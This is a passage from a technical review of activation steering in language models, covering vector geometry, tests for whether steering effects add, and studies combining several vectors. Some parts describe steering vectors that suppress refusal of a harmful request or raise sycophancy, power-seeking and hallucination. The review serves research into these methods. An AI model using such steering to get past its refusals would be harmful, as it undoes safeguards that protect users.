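However, making vectors perpendicular changes them. If three vectors start with pairwise cosines of 0.8, the first is unchanged, but the third afterwards has a cosine of only 0.54 with its original. If the shared part caused some of a vector's effect, removing it may remove that effect too. The order also matters, because the first vector keeps the whole shared part.

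### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for one behaviour

Perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect. A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, started with a vector that makes the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8. An optimiser then adjusted a new vector until it produced nearly the same activations at layer 16 as the original. After each adjustment, a projection step removed any part of the new vector that lay along the earlier ones. Repeating the search gave more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that made the model write code.

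The model's activations have 2,048 coordinates, so at most 2,048 directions can be mutually perpendicular. The code vectors made up about 40% of that maximum. Most produced Python, and a few produced other languages. After about the 900th vector the effect became unreliable, and later vectors mostly led to ordinary refusals or to answers without code. The same method produced similarly large sets of vectors for some unrelated behaviours, such as answering in the voice of an alien species.

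These vectors are weaker than the original, which had length 7. The new ones needed a length of about 20, and those shortened to 7 no longer produced code. The new vectors may work by pushing the network into states it never enters on its own. But they also worked on prompts other than the one used to find them, so their effect doesn't depend on that one input.

At first the vectors didn't seem to combine. When the average of the first 20 was added, the model still refused the test prompt, a harmful request, as it normally would. But the average of n perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √n. This average had a length of about 4.5, well below the length of 7 at which single vectors had already stopped working. When the averages were multiplied by √n, the model produced code again.

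The repaired average is an example of effects that don't add. With eight or more vectors, each contributes a component of length 7 or less, which would do nothing visible alone, but together the components make the model produce code. Their effects may add inside the network, but the visible behaviour changes only when the total passes some threshold.

One possible explanation is that all the vectors have a small component along a single direction for code. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of mutually perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors have equal cosines, each cosine can be at most 0.035. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of at most 0.7 along the code direction. The original vector, with length 7, would need a cosine of 0.1 for a component of the same size. If this explanation is right, a vector that reliably produces code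 could be 84 degrees away from the direction responsible.

The other explanation is that the later layers turn different inputs into similar outputs, which a nonlinear network can easily do. Activations at layer 16 were much more alike under different code vectors than under random ones, but this is weak support because the search had selected the code vectors for this similarity. Both explanations could be partly true, and neither supports treating the original vector as the model's only direction for code.

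### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one vector as the direction of a concept. For weak steering, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change in output ≈ αJv

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv. Adding n has no effect on the output, so v and v + n are equally good steering vectors. Any multiple of n works too, which gives infinitely many alternatives.

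The argument is sound if such an n exists and the response is linear. But a direction that is harmless to first order may still matter when vectors are strong or a second vector is present. The second derivatives determine whether two vectors interfere, and Venkatesh and Kurapath leave those to future work.

The experiments cover five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. But the random vector had length 1, while the steering vector was an average difference kept at its original length. If the steering vector was much longer, the random vector was a very small disturbance.

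A better test in their appendix adds random perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector and measures how far the next-token scores move. These vectors moved the scores 85–105% as far as the steering vector did in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. A vector with Jn = 0 would hardly have moved them, so most random perpendicular directions do affect the scores.

Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret these results differently, because replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even further. But the replacement also removes the original vector's effect. If two perpendicular vectors of equal length have equally large effects, then by simple geometry, adding one should move the scores 0.71 times as far as swapping one for the other. The measured ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

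They also report that activations vary appreciably in only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. They take the rest as an estimate of the space of harmless directions, but acknowledge that they haven't verified this. The output may be very sensitive to a direction in which activations rarely vary. The estimate also used only 200 prompts, and if each prompt supplied one activation, most dimensions would look empty.

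The comparison between methods of making vectors is more convincing. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector and a second vector along the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the resulting trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This agreement is informative only if both vectors move the scores well away from their unsteered values. Still, it is consistent with Braun's similar result for vectors built from different kinds of training prompt.

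### Cosine as a measure of independence

If many vectors have the same effect, the cosine between the vectors for two traits depends on which ones the developer has. Suppose that v₁ = (1, 0, 0) steers towards caution, v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) steers towards concision, and n = (0, 1, 0) has no first-order effect on the output. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0. Replacing v₁ with v₁ + n raises it to 0.42, and replacing it with v₁ − n lowers it to −0.42. All three caution vectors work equally well alone under weak steering, so a developer could report that caution and concision are independent, aligned or opposed, depending on which one they used.

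The cosine between Jv₁ and Jv₂ would be more informative, because it compares the changes that the two vectors make to the output. If both vectors produce code by changing token scores in the same way, it would be close to 1 even if the vectors are perpendicular. But it is a first-order measure, so it can't detect an interaction of the form aᵀHb.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) tests independence more directly, by removing one direction from the activations and measuring the effect on another in later layers. The two directions were perpendicular and both affected the same behaviour, yet removing either one made the other less prominent later in the network. The paper therefore proposes a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at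 any layer under study.

Some directions come close to meeting this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once had a steadily larger effect on behaviour, although the gains eventually shrank. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such improvement. These experiments only removed directions, so they don't establish that vectors chosen this way could be added without interference. They do show that a cosine of 0 at one layer is too weak a test, even for directions deliberately made perpendicular.

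## How to test whether steering effects add

The angle between two steering vectors doesn't show whether their effects add, so an experimenter has to steer with both at once and measure the result. If one vector is meant to make replies cautious and the other concise, a reply with both traits isn't enough to show that the effects add. The model might have replied that way without steering, or one vector might have produced both traits.

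### The interaction formula

The basic test runs the same prompts four times: without steering, with each vector alone, and with both. If E is the average score for some behaviour in a run, then

interaction = E(both) − E(first) − E(second) + E(neither)

An interaction of zero means that the effects are additive. A negative interaction means that the vectors together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. Regrouping the terms gives

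interaction = [E(both) − E(second)] − [E(first) − E(neither)]

This is the effect of the first vector when the second is present, minus its effect alone, so it measures interference directly.

All four runs must use the same measure. Suppose the first vector is for caution, the second is for concision, and the measure is caution. E(second) is then how cautious the replies are with only the concision vector, which may differ from E(neither). An experimenter who skips this run would mistake the concision vector's ordinary side effect on caution for interference between the two vectors.

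Side effects are hard to predict from the cosine between two steering vectors. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered four models with the vector for one behaviour and measured the change in another, 1,176 times in all. The cosine between the two vectors correlated only weakly with the change (.29), and the size of the cosine was almost unrelated to the size of the change (.04). Side effects can also be one-way, which a cosine can't predict because it is the same whichever vector is used to steer. When *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) steered a Qwen model as it wrote summaries, a toxicity vector made the sentiment more negative, but a sentiment vector left toxicity almost unchanged.

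With three vectors, the same subtraction leaves the interactions within each pair as well as the three-way interaction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of instructions about format, persona and urgency, subtracts the baseline and the three separate effects from the result with all three instructions. It calls the entire remainder the three-way interaction. Separating the pairwise interactions from the three-way interaction requires testing all eight combinations of the three vectors, and five vectors would require 32.

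Interactions are also noisy, because the formula combines the errors of four averages. For a behaviour that appears in about half of the replies, 100 independent prompts per run give each average a standard error of 0.05, and the interaction a standard error of 0.10. For an interaction of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero, each run would need about 400 prompts. Using the same prompts in every run usually reduces the noise, because some of the variation between prompts cancels.

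### The choice of scale

Effects that add on one scale may not add on another. Suppose an unsteered model shows a behaviour with probability 0.2, each vector alone raises this to 0.6, and both together raise it to 0.9. The odds for a probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.

| Run | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
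| First alone | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Second alone | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| Interaction | −0.1 | 6.25 | 0 |

The combined effect of the two vectors is less than the sum of their separate effects in probability and far more than the sum in odds. It is exactly the sum in log-odds, because each vector multiplies the odds by 6 whether or not the other is present.

For rare behaviours, the probability scale produces the opposite error. If the baseline is 0.02 and each vector alone gives 0.10, additivity in log-odds predicts 0.38 for both together. Additivity in probability predicts only 0.18, so the interaction on that scale is +0.20, and the vectors appear to reinforce each other even though their effects add in log-odds.

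Log-odds are the natural scale for a choice between two answers. A transformer turns its token scores into probabilities with an exponential, as word2vec does, so the log-odds between two answers are the difference between their scores. A vector that always shifts this difference by the same amount is additive in log-odds.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it would say various statements that express traits such as narcissism. They varied both the strength m of a steering vector and the number N of example answers in the prompt, up to 128, and fitted

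log-odds = b + a·m + γN^k

where b, a, γ and k are constants for each trait. The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated at .98 with the model's behaviour. A vector and a set of examples therefore add in log-odds, at least on average. This is encouraging for pairs of vectors, but Bigelow and colleagues never added two vectors, and the pattern broke down at high strengths.

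Averaging probabilities over prompts can also create an interaction in log-odds. Suppose that the probabilities in the table hold for half of the prompts and that the model never shows the behaviour on the other half. The averages are then 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.45, and their log-odds give an interaction of −0.70, even though the vectors don't interfere on any prompt. Since steering vectors often do nothing on some prompts, it is better to compute the log-odds for each prompt and then average them.

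A few interactions don't depend on the scale. Suppose each vector alone raises a score from 40 to 60, but both together lower it to 30. No rescaling that keeps the scores in order will make these effects additive, because the first vector raises the score alone but lowers it when the second is present.

### Ceilings and judge scores

Free text rarely comes with a probability, so experimenters usually ask another language model to grade it. The grading scale has a maximum, which can make vectors appear to interfere when they don't. If two vectors each raise a trait from 4 to 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, additivity predicts 12. Even the highest possible joint score, 10, gives an interaction of −2, which counts as interference however well the vectors combine. Lower steering strengths can keep the predicted sum within the scale.

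A one-point difference in grade may also represent different amounts of the trait at different places on the scale. A judge may give a 6 to a reply with one caveat but an 8 only to a reply with six. An interaction of one point could then come from how the judge uses the scale rather than from the model. An experimenter could instead sample several replies to each prompt, calculate the fraction that show the trait, and convert it to log-odds.

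### A worked example with cues in a conversation

The choice of score made a large difference in a study of film recommendations. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave models conversations with cues about the user's race, gender or age, such as slang or a mention of a holiday, and then asked for five films. They combined cues in the context rather than steering vectors, but the test for additivity is the same. Each mixed conversation contained two kinds of cues, such as two cues about race and two about gender. Its comparison conversations kept the two cues of one kind and replaced the other two with neutral remarks.

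Yan and colleagues measured how far the plot descriptions of recommended films shifted from those of films recommended after a neutral conversation. The score was 1 minus the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two sets of descriptions. They regressed the shift in the mixed conversation on the sum of the two separate shifts. If the effects added, the slope would be 1, but it was 0.39 to 0.49 in three models. On average, the shift in the mixed conversation was 28–38% smaller than the sum.

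Part of this shortfall may come from the score. The distance between two texts is almost never zero, and new wording in a conversation can change some of the films even if it gives no hint about the user. Suppose this background change is 0.1 and each kind of cue adds 0.1. Each separate shift is 0.2 and the joint shift is 0.3, which is 25% below the sum of 0.4 even though the cues don't interact, because the sum counts the background twice. Including E(neither), here the distance between two neutral conversations, would correct for this, but the regression leaves it out.

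Noise also flattens the slope, because each separate shift comes from a single list of five films, and random error in a predictor pulls a regression slope towards zero. If a constant proportional shortfall were the only cause, a slope of 0.44 would mean that the joint shift was 56% below the sum, much more than the shortfall Yan and colleagues measured. The average shortfall is therefore a better figure to use than the slope.

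Yan and colleagues also counted how many recommended films matched a stereotype, this time using all four terms of the formula. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 90 comparisons for the first kind of cue in each pair showed an interaction, and 3 of 90 did for the second kind. The average interaction for the first kind was −0.0007. Counts out of five films are coarse and could miss small interactions, but an average this close to zero is hard to reconcile with a general loss of a third. The conclusion that personalisation is less than additive therefore holds for the distance score but mostly not for the stereotype counts.

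The study also found that in Llama-3-8B, race and gender cues together changed activations by roughly a weighted sum of the changes each caused alone, with average weights of 0.84 and 0.80. Across all models and pairs of cues, such sums left 30–42% of the joint change's length unexplained. With steering, the developer adds the vectors directly, so both weights are exactly 1 at the point of addition and any interaction must arise later in the network.

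### Controls from the analogy debate

The four runs already contain two of the controls that critics of word analogies asked for, and the others have counterparts too.

| Analogy control | Steering counterpart | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| ONLY-B: the word nearest to b | The unsteered model | The behaviour was already there |
| IGNORE-A: a* + b | One vector alone | One vector does all the work |
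| ADD-OPPOSITE: the offset backwards | The reversed vector, −v | A push either way has the same effect |
| Shuffled pairs | A shuffled-label or random vector of equal length | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect |

IGNORE-A has a loose counterpart in steering. The literal version would add the average activation with the trait but not subtract the average activation without it. For a sum of steering vectors, it is more useful to test whether one of them would have been enough.

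If a concision vector weakens the effect of a caution vector, the experimenter can also replace the concision vector with a random vector of the same length and see whether caution falls as much. If it does, the loss comes from crowding, which any extra vector causes by taking up part of the next layer's input. If it doesn't, the loss has something to do with concision.

Matching vectors by length is imperfect because the model may be more sensitive to some directions than others. *SteerCheck* (2026) therefore matches them by how much they disturb the model on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour. It measures this disturbance over 16 tokens using the KL divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities with and without steering. It then adjusts each vector's strength until the divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11. This makes a random vector a fairer comparison, although the match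 depends on which prompts the experimenter picks.

### Shuffled pairs and shuffled labels

Shuffling needs more care, because the version used for word pairs has no effect on a steering vector. Let p_i be the activation with the trait for pair i, and n_i the activation without it. The difference-in-means vector is

v = (1/N) Σ (p_i − n_i) = (1/N) Σ p_i − (1/N) Σ n_i

Now pair each p_i with a different partner, n_π(i), where π is any reordering of the numbers from 1 to N:

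(1/N) Σ (p_i − n_π(i)) = (1/N) Σ p_i − (1/N) Σ n_π(i) = v

The last sum contains the same activations in another order, so the vector doesn't change. In the earlier toy example with two countries and two capitals, the right and wrong pairs both give an average offset of (10, 0).

A difference-in-means vector can therefore capture only a class-level direction, from the typical activation without a trait to the typical activation with it. Like the classifier in LRCos, it can't represent which capital belongs to which country. This matters less for steering than for analogies, since a developer who wants more caution usually wants the same shift on every prompt. Matched pairs are still useful because they put the same topics in both classes, so the topics cancel. They still cancel if the partners are reshuffled.

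A useful control has to shuffle the labels instead. Raj reversed each pair with probability ½ before averaging the differences, so about half of them pointed the wrong way. With 900 pairs, this typically shrinks the part that all the differences share to about 1/√900, or 3%, of its original size.

Rescaling the shuffled vector to the original length partly undoes this cancellation. The incidental differences between pairs also shrink when averaged, so rescaling enlarges them along with what remains of the shared part. The result is typically about as close to the trait direction as the difference from a single pair, though it may point the opposite way. One shuffled vector can therefore have a real effect, so only the average over many is a fair control. Raj used 20 shuffled vectors for each setting. Reversing exactly half of the pairs would be cleaner, because the shared part then cancels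 completely.

### Single vectors under these controls

Steering vectors outperform random and shuffled-label vectors in multiple-choice tests. Raj tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and refusal. Across 109 settings, the real vectors moved the probability of the chosen answer by 0.124 on average in the intended direction. Random vectors of equal length, shuffled-label vectors and random vectors matched by KL divergence all had effects near zero. This is better evidence than the analogy test provided, because it rules out the possibility that any change of that size would have the same effect.

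The same vectors did less well in free text. A judge graded replies to 24 open-ended prompts per behaviour on a scale of 0 to 4, without knowing which vector was in use:

| Behaviour | Vector reversed | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only the sycophancy vector works in both directions. The model makes up more when the hallucination vector is added, but also when it is subtracted, which suggests that some of the increase comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Similarly, in Linzen's word analogy tests, moving away from the plural often still returned the plural.

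The refusal scores show why the unsteered run matters. Adding the vector makes refusal slightly weaker than no steering, even though replies with the vector added score 0.26 higher than replies with it reversed. Comparing only those two sets of replies would make the vector look successful. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) scores free text by comparing the two signs, and finds that difference-in-means vectors do best on most datasets, as they do in multiple choice. This comparison is reasonable for ranking ways of making vectors, but it doesn't establish that adding any of them works better than not steering.

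Multiple-choice tests also have an artefact, similar to the near neighbours in the analogy test, in which a vector favours an answer's letter rather than its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, made vectors from questions in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then gave the letters new meanings and used the same vectors. If a vector represented "expected", it should have favoured whichever letter now had that meaning, but the vectors mostly continued to favour the old letter. With the original letters, they moved the gap between the two answers' scores by 4.63. Across the five possible reassignments, they moved the old letters' gap by 3.00 to 4.13, but the gap between the intended meanings by only −0.97 to 2.18.

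A component with only 15.4% of each vector's squared length kept 96.3% of the letter effect. It was made from directions to which the answer letters were especially sensitive. On a dataset of moral judgments about everyday actions, however, the vectors followed the meaning, and the Qwen model tended to follow it more than the other models did.

Such an artefact would be especially misleading when testing pairs of vectors. If both vectors contain a push towards "A", they will reinforce each other whenever A is the expected answer, even if their traits have nothing in common. An experimenter can prevent this by using each letter equally often in both classes of examples, so that the letter cancels out of the average, and can check for it by changing the letters in the test.

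Gao and colleagues also tested published vectors on free-text replies from two Llama-2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice scores but no clear effect on the replies. The sycophancy vector had a slightly negative effect on the multiple-choice score (−0.48) but made the replies more sycophantic. An interaction measured with answer letters may therefore be a poor predictor of how two vectors together affect a written reply.

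### Predicting which vectors work

Predicting from the training examples which vectors will succeed would save a lot of work. In multiple-choice tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions and when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. The pairing affects how well these differences agree but not the vector itself, so re-pairing the examples could show how much of the agreement comes from the pairs and how much from the position of the two classes.

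Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relation in free text. They made vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits and writing styles to impressions of Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 grade the replies from 0 to 100. The separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score (p = 0.756).

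The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Braun's index divides the distance between the two class averages by the spread within the classes, so a distance of 2 gives an index of 4 if the spread is 0.5, but 1 if the spread is 2. Bas and Novak didn't divide the difference by the spread, and they describe it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. They also compared very different behaviours. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, but 51.4 on public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting.

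Separation is more useful for choosing a layer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) computed Braun's index at 22 layers for five behaviours in three models. Trying only the three layers with the highest index gave a median of 97% of the best possible improvement in multiple choice, and 90–100% in free text. But activations couldn't consistently predict whether steering would succeed on a particular free-text prompt. A test of two vectors together therefore also needs runs of each vector alone on the same prompts.

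Experimenters should also choose the strengths on one set of prompts and run the test on another. When Raj did this, the gains in behaviour were almost the same on the test prompts, but general ability held up less well. Of 24 settings chosen to lower scores by at most one percentage point on any of three benchmarks, only 9 met that limit on new questions, although some of the others failed because the statistical test was strict.

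### Where the parallel with analogies fails

Steering is a causal intervention, in which the experimenter changes the model's state and records the resulting output. If a real vector outperforms matched random ones, its direction must have influenced the output. An analogy score can't establish this, because the test only compares the positions of vectors and never uses the offset to change a model's computation.

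Free text also has no fixed list of answers and no input exclusion. The model's unsteered reply is always a possible outcome, so a useless vector can leave it unchanged. Multiple-choice scoring brings back some of the old problem. Raj's score, for example, compares only the probabilities of the two permitted answers. A model that steering had pushed towards nonsense could still score well if the intended answer was more probable than the other, even if both were very unlikely.

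The typical errors also differ, since the offset method usually stays at b while steering often pushes too far. Bas and Novak found that as steering strength increased, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence dropped steadily. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting.

Braun and colleagues describe summaries failing in two stages once the steering strength exceeds about 2. The model first invents facts that suit the trait, such as good news when steered towards positive sentiment, and then repeats words associated with the trait. The toxicity vector had little effect below a strength of 2, and at higher strengths the model often fell into loops of toxic words. A toxicity classifier gives these loops a high score, so without a separate measure of coherence they would count as successes.

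Adding a second vector also increases the total push, so two vectors can appear to interact merely because the model responds unevenly to strength. An experimenter can check this by treating a double dose of one vector as a pair. In news summaries by a Llama model with one billion parameters, Braun and colleagues measured an average sentiment of −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2, on a scale from −1 to 1. The interaction of the sentiment vector with itself is therefore

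0.79 − 0.20 − 0.20 + (−0.08) = 0.31

In the negative direction, the scores were −0.30 and −0.55, and the same calculation gives −0.03. A second vector that appeared to boost positive sentiment by 0.31 would have done no more than doubling the first. The same check works for a shortfall. If doubling the caution vector falls as far short of the additive prediction as adding a concision vector does, the likelier cause is too much steering in total.

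## Measured outcomes for pairs and triples of vectors

Experiments that add several steering vectors at once have found that some combinations keep every trait, while others lose one or all of them. The reasons are less clear, because the main studies left out some of the runs needed to distinguish interference between vectors from side effects and from too much total steering. The studies also differ in how many vectors they add, where they add them, and how strongly.

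### Five behaviours in one vector

In an early test, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards and away from five behaviours: myopia (taking a small reward now over a larger one later), wealth seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. Each behaviour had about 1,000 questions with two possible answers. The paper used half of them to compute a difference-in-means vector and the rest for tuning and testing. The score was the share of answers that matched the behaviour. When applied individually at layer 15, four of the vectors shifted the score in both directions, while the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

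The experimenters then merged all five vectors into one and added it at layer 15. They tried eight versions, which used the mean or the sum, tuned or equal weights, and addition or subtraction. Only myopia showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector generally lowered the anti-immigration score and subtracting it raised the score, the opposite of the intended effect. No version kept a substantial effect on wealth seeking, and some made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

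However, six of the eight versions are poor tests of addition. Taking the mean of five vectors divides each strength by five, and equal weights ignore the tuned strengths, which for addition ranged from 0.5 for agreeableness to 2 for myopia. Only the weighted sum adds each vector at the strength that worked best for that vector alone. Adding this sum affected myopia more than adding the myopia vector alone did, but subtracting it still failed, raising myopia above the unsteered level when it should have lowered it.

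The sycophancy vector may partly explain the poor result. It had little effect at any strength, so the search had little evidence for choosing its best strength. For subtraction, the search chose 5, compared with 0.5 to 2 for the other vectors. The least effective vector therefore had more than half of the total weight in the subtracted sum (5 out of 9.5). The vectors kept their original lengths, so these weights don't exactly match the size of each vector's contribution, but the sum was still a poor test of the other four.

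Spreading the vectors over layers 11 to 15, one per layer, looked more promising. The experimenters gave all five the same strength and varied it from −2 to 2. Myopia and wealth seeking changed about as much as they had with their own vectors alone. Agreeableness and opposition to immigration changed less, and erratically. The model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text and code fell by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of −1 and 1.

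Van der Weij and colleagues think separate injection disturbs each behaviour's activation pattern less. But it doesn't keep the vectors separate, since after layer 15 the residual stream contains all five, as well as the layers' responses to the earlier ones. Separate injection also had a tuning advantage, because the paper reports 81 strengths for it and only one fixed strength for each merged version. A merged vector might have done better with the same sweep.

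The study used a control vector with shuffled coordinates, which has the same length as the original, only in a separate experiment on coding ability. For single vectors, it reports only each vector's effect on the behaviour it targets. The reversed anti-immigration score could therefore be a side effect of the other four vectors, without any interference.

### A retest of separate layers

Results from more recent models give mixed support for using separate layers. In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) used both approaches as baselines for their own method. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B towards two groups of undesirable traits, one of four and one of three, and had a language model grade free-text replies from 1 to 5. They measured control as the slope of the grade against steering strength.

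Separate layers gave the steeper slope in 17 of 28 comparisons, with 11 of 14 on Llama but only 6 of 14 on Mistral.

The merged vector was again a mean, so each trait received a third or a quarter of the strength it had in the separate version. If grades rose in proportion to strength, separate layers would give slopes three or four times as steep even if interference were the same. For power-seeking in Llama, with difference-in-means vectors, the slope was 0.216 with separate layers and 0.026 with the merged vector, an eightfold difference that a fourfold dilution can't fully explain. For hallucination in the same model, with vectors made by optimisation, the slopes were 1.518 and 1.376, so the merged vector did nearly as well at a third of the strength.

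In Mistral, injecting the optimised vectors separately reversed the effect on hallucination (−0.462, compared with 0.515 for the merged vector). The layer-selection procedure had put the hallucination vector at layer 2, which may have been a bad place for it. Using separate layers helps only if each vector is injected at a layer where it works.

### All pairs of 19 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested many more combinations. They steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, such as humorous, sarcastic and optimistic. They used difference-in-means vectors at their original lengths, and added both vectors in a pair at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5, the highest used in the single-vector runs. Another language model scored the replies for each trait from 0 to 100.

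They first sorted the traits into defaults and steerable traits. A trait is a default ("natural" in the paper) if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is steerable if it scores below 70 without steering and steering adds at least 10 points. Of the 19 traits, three were defaults and 16 were steerable.

The label for a pair depends on each trait's joint score and drop. The drop is the highest score from the trait's own vector minus the joint score.

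| Label | Condition | Pairs | Average cosine between the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50 and neither drops by more than 20 | 64 | 0.13 |
| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50 and the other drops by more than 20 | 67 | −0.02 |
| Destructive | Both traits drop by more than 20 | 40 | 0.24 |

These conditions overlap. If one trait falls from 90 to 60 and the other from 80 to 20, the pair is both dominant and destructive. Some pairs also meet none of the conditions, such as one in which the first trait falls from 60 to 45 and the second stays at 80. Zeng and colleagues still gave every pair exactly one label, so the counts depend somewhat on how they settled such cases.

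The labels follow the type of trait closely:

| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Average sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two defaults (3 pairs) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One default, one steerable (48 pairs) | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable (120 pairs) | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

All 40 destructive pairs combine two steerable traits, and they make up a third of such pairs. Zeng and colleagues conclude that destructive interference occurs only between traits that are easy to manipulate. They also conclude that default traits act as anchors, meaning that a default trait may suppress its partner but the two never collapse together.

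### What a useless pair would score

A simpler explanation is that default traits score high whatever the vectors do. Suppose two vectors cancel completely, so the model replies as if unsteered. A default trait that scores 85 unsteered and 90 with its own vector then drops by 5 points, while a steerable trait that scores 10 unsteered and 80 with its own vector drops by 70. Two default traits would count as constructive, a default trait with a steerable one as dominant, and two steerable traits as destructive.

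The definitions would therefore keep default traits out of the destructive category even if the sum had no effect. A high joint score for a default trait mostly reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. Linzen's ONLY-B baseline showed the same problem in analogies, where the right word was often close to b even without the offset.

This doesn't rule out anchoring. Strong steering can also damage a default behaviour, but when a default trait was paired with a steerable one, it apparently never did so badly enough for both traits to fail. However, the evidence comes from only three default traits, each appearing in 16 of the 48 mixed pairs. One is loquaciousness, which a damaged, rambling reply might still display.

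The 120 pairs of steerable traits are more informative about adding vectors. Both traits survived in 35 pairs (29%), one in 38% and neither in 33%. Most of the 35 successes probably needed both vectors to work, since the model doesn't show these traits strongly without steering. A few could have succeeded anyway, because a trait that scores 60 unsteered and 75 with its own vector would meet the conditions even if the vector had no effect in the sum.

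Part of a drop may also come from the choice of layer, since the joint scores are for layer 20 only. If the single-vector maximum covers every layer tested, a trait that peaks at layer 25 would show a drop even without a second vector. Zeng and colleagues report that the best layers cluster tightly, so this probably affects only some traits.

### Too much steering in total

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the study has no control using random vectors of equal length. Without one, a loss could come from crowding or from steering too strongly overall, rather than from the second trait.

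The length of the summed vector may matter. Given the average cosines in the table, and assuming vectors of equal length, the sum is as long as a single vector at a strength of 3.5 for dominant pairs, 3.8 for constructive pairs and 3.9 for destructive pairs. The single-vector runs stopped at 2.5, so nobody knows whether the traits would have survived their own vectors at these much higher strengths.

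Several of the destructive pairs, including angry with evil and evil with sarcastic, are hard to explain unless the combined steering is too strong. Writers often combine these traits, so their vectors probably overlap and should reinforce each other. Bas and Novak found that trait scores rise and then fall as a single vector gets stronger, so this reinforcement could push both traits past their peak. Doubling the strength of each vector on its own would test this. Other pairs, such as somber with humorous, may fail because the two traits are hard to fit into one text.

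Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, supply some of the missing controls, though in other models and with one vector at a time. They steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B with around 50 vectors each and graded every reply on 67 behaviours, on a scale of 1 to 4. Random directions changed the grades by only about 0.007 points, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25, so disturbing the model at these strengths has very little effect by itself. But they limited each vector to strengths at which the text stayed intact, so their result doesn't rule out a larger effect from disturbance alone when two vectors are added at a fixed strength of 2.5.

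They also found significant side effects in 33–50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested, so the drop in the labels above mixes side effects with interference. Suppose that optimism scores 40 without steering and 80 with its own vector, and that an anger vector alone lowers it from 40 to 15. If the effects add, the two vectors together give a score of 80 − 25 = 55. The 25-point drop counts as a loss, although neither vector has changed the other's effect. Side effects can't account for every loss, because a trait that scores 10 without steering has only 10 points to lose to a side effect.

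### Weaker doses in a similar model

*PERSONA* (2026) successfully combined two personality vectors in Qwen2.5-7B, also at layer 20 but at a strength of 1.0. An outgoing vector raised extraversion from 45.4 to 85.0, and a compassionate vector raised agreeableness from 90.8 to 95.9. With both vectors, the scores were 85.6 and 96.2, so neither trait scored lower than it did with its own vector alone. However, agreeableness would count as a default here, which would make this a mixed pair, and 26 of the 48 mixed pairs in Qwen3-8B also kept both traits.

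The lower strength should have helped. If the vectors are similarly long, the second-order interaction is about six times as large at a strength of 2.5 each as at 1.0 each. But one pair in a different model isn't enough to tell how much of the success came from the lower strength.

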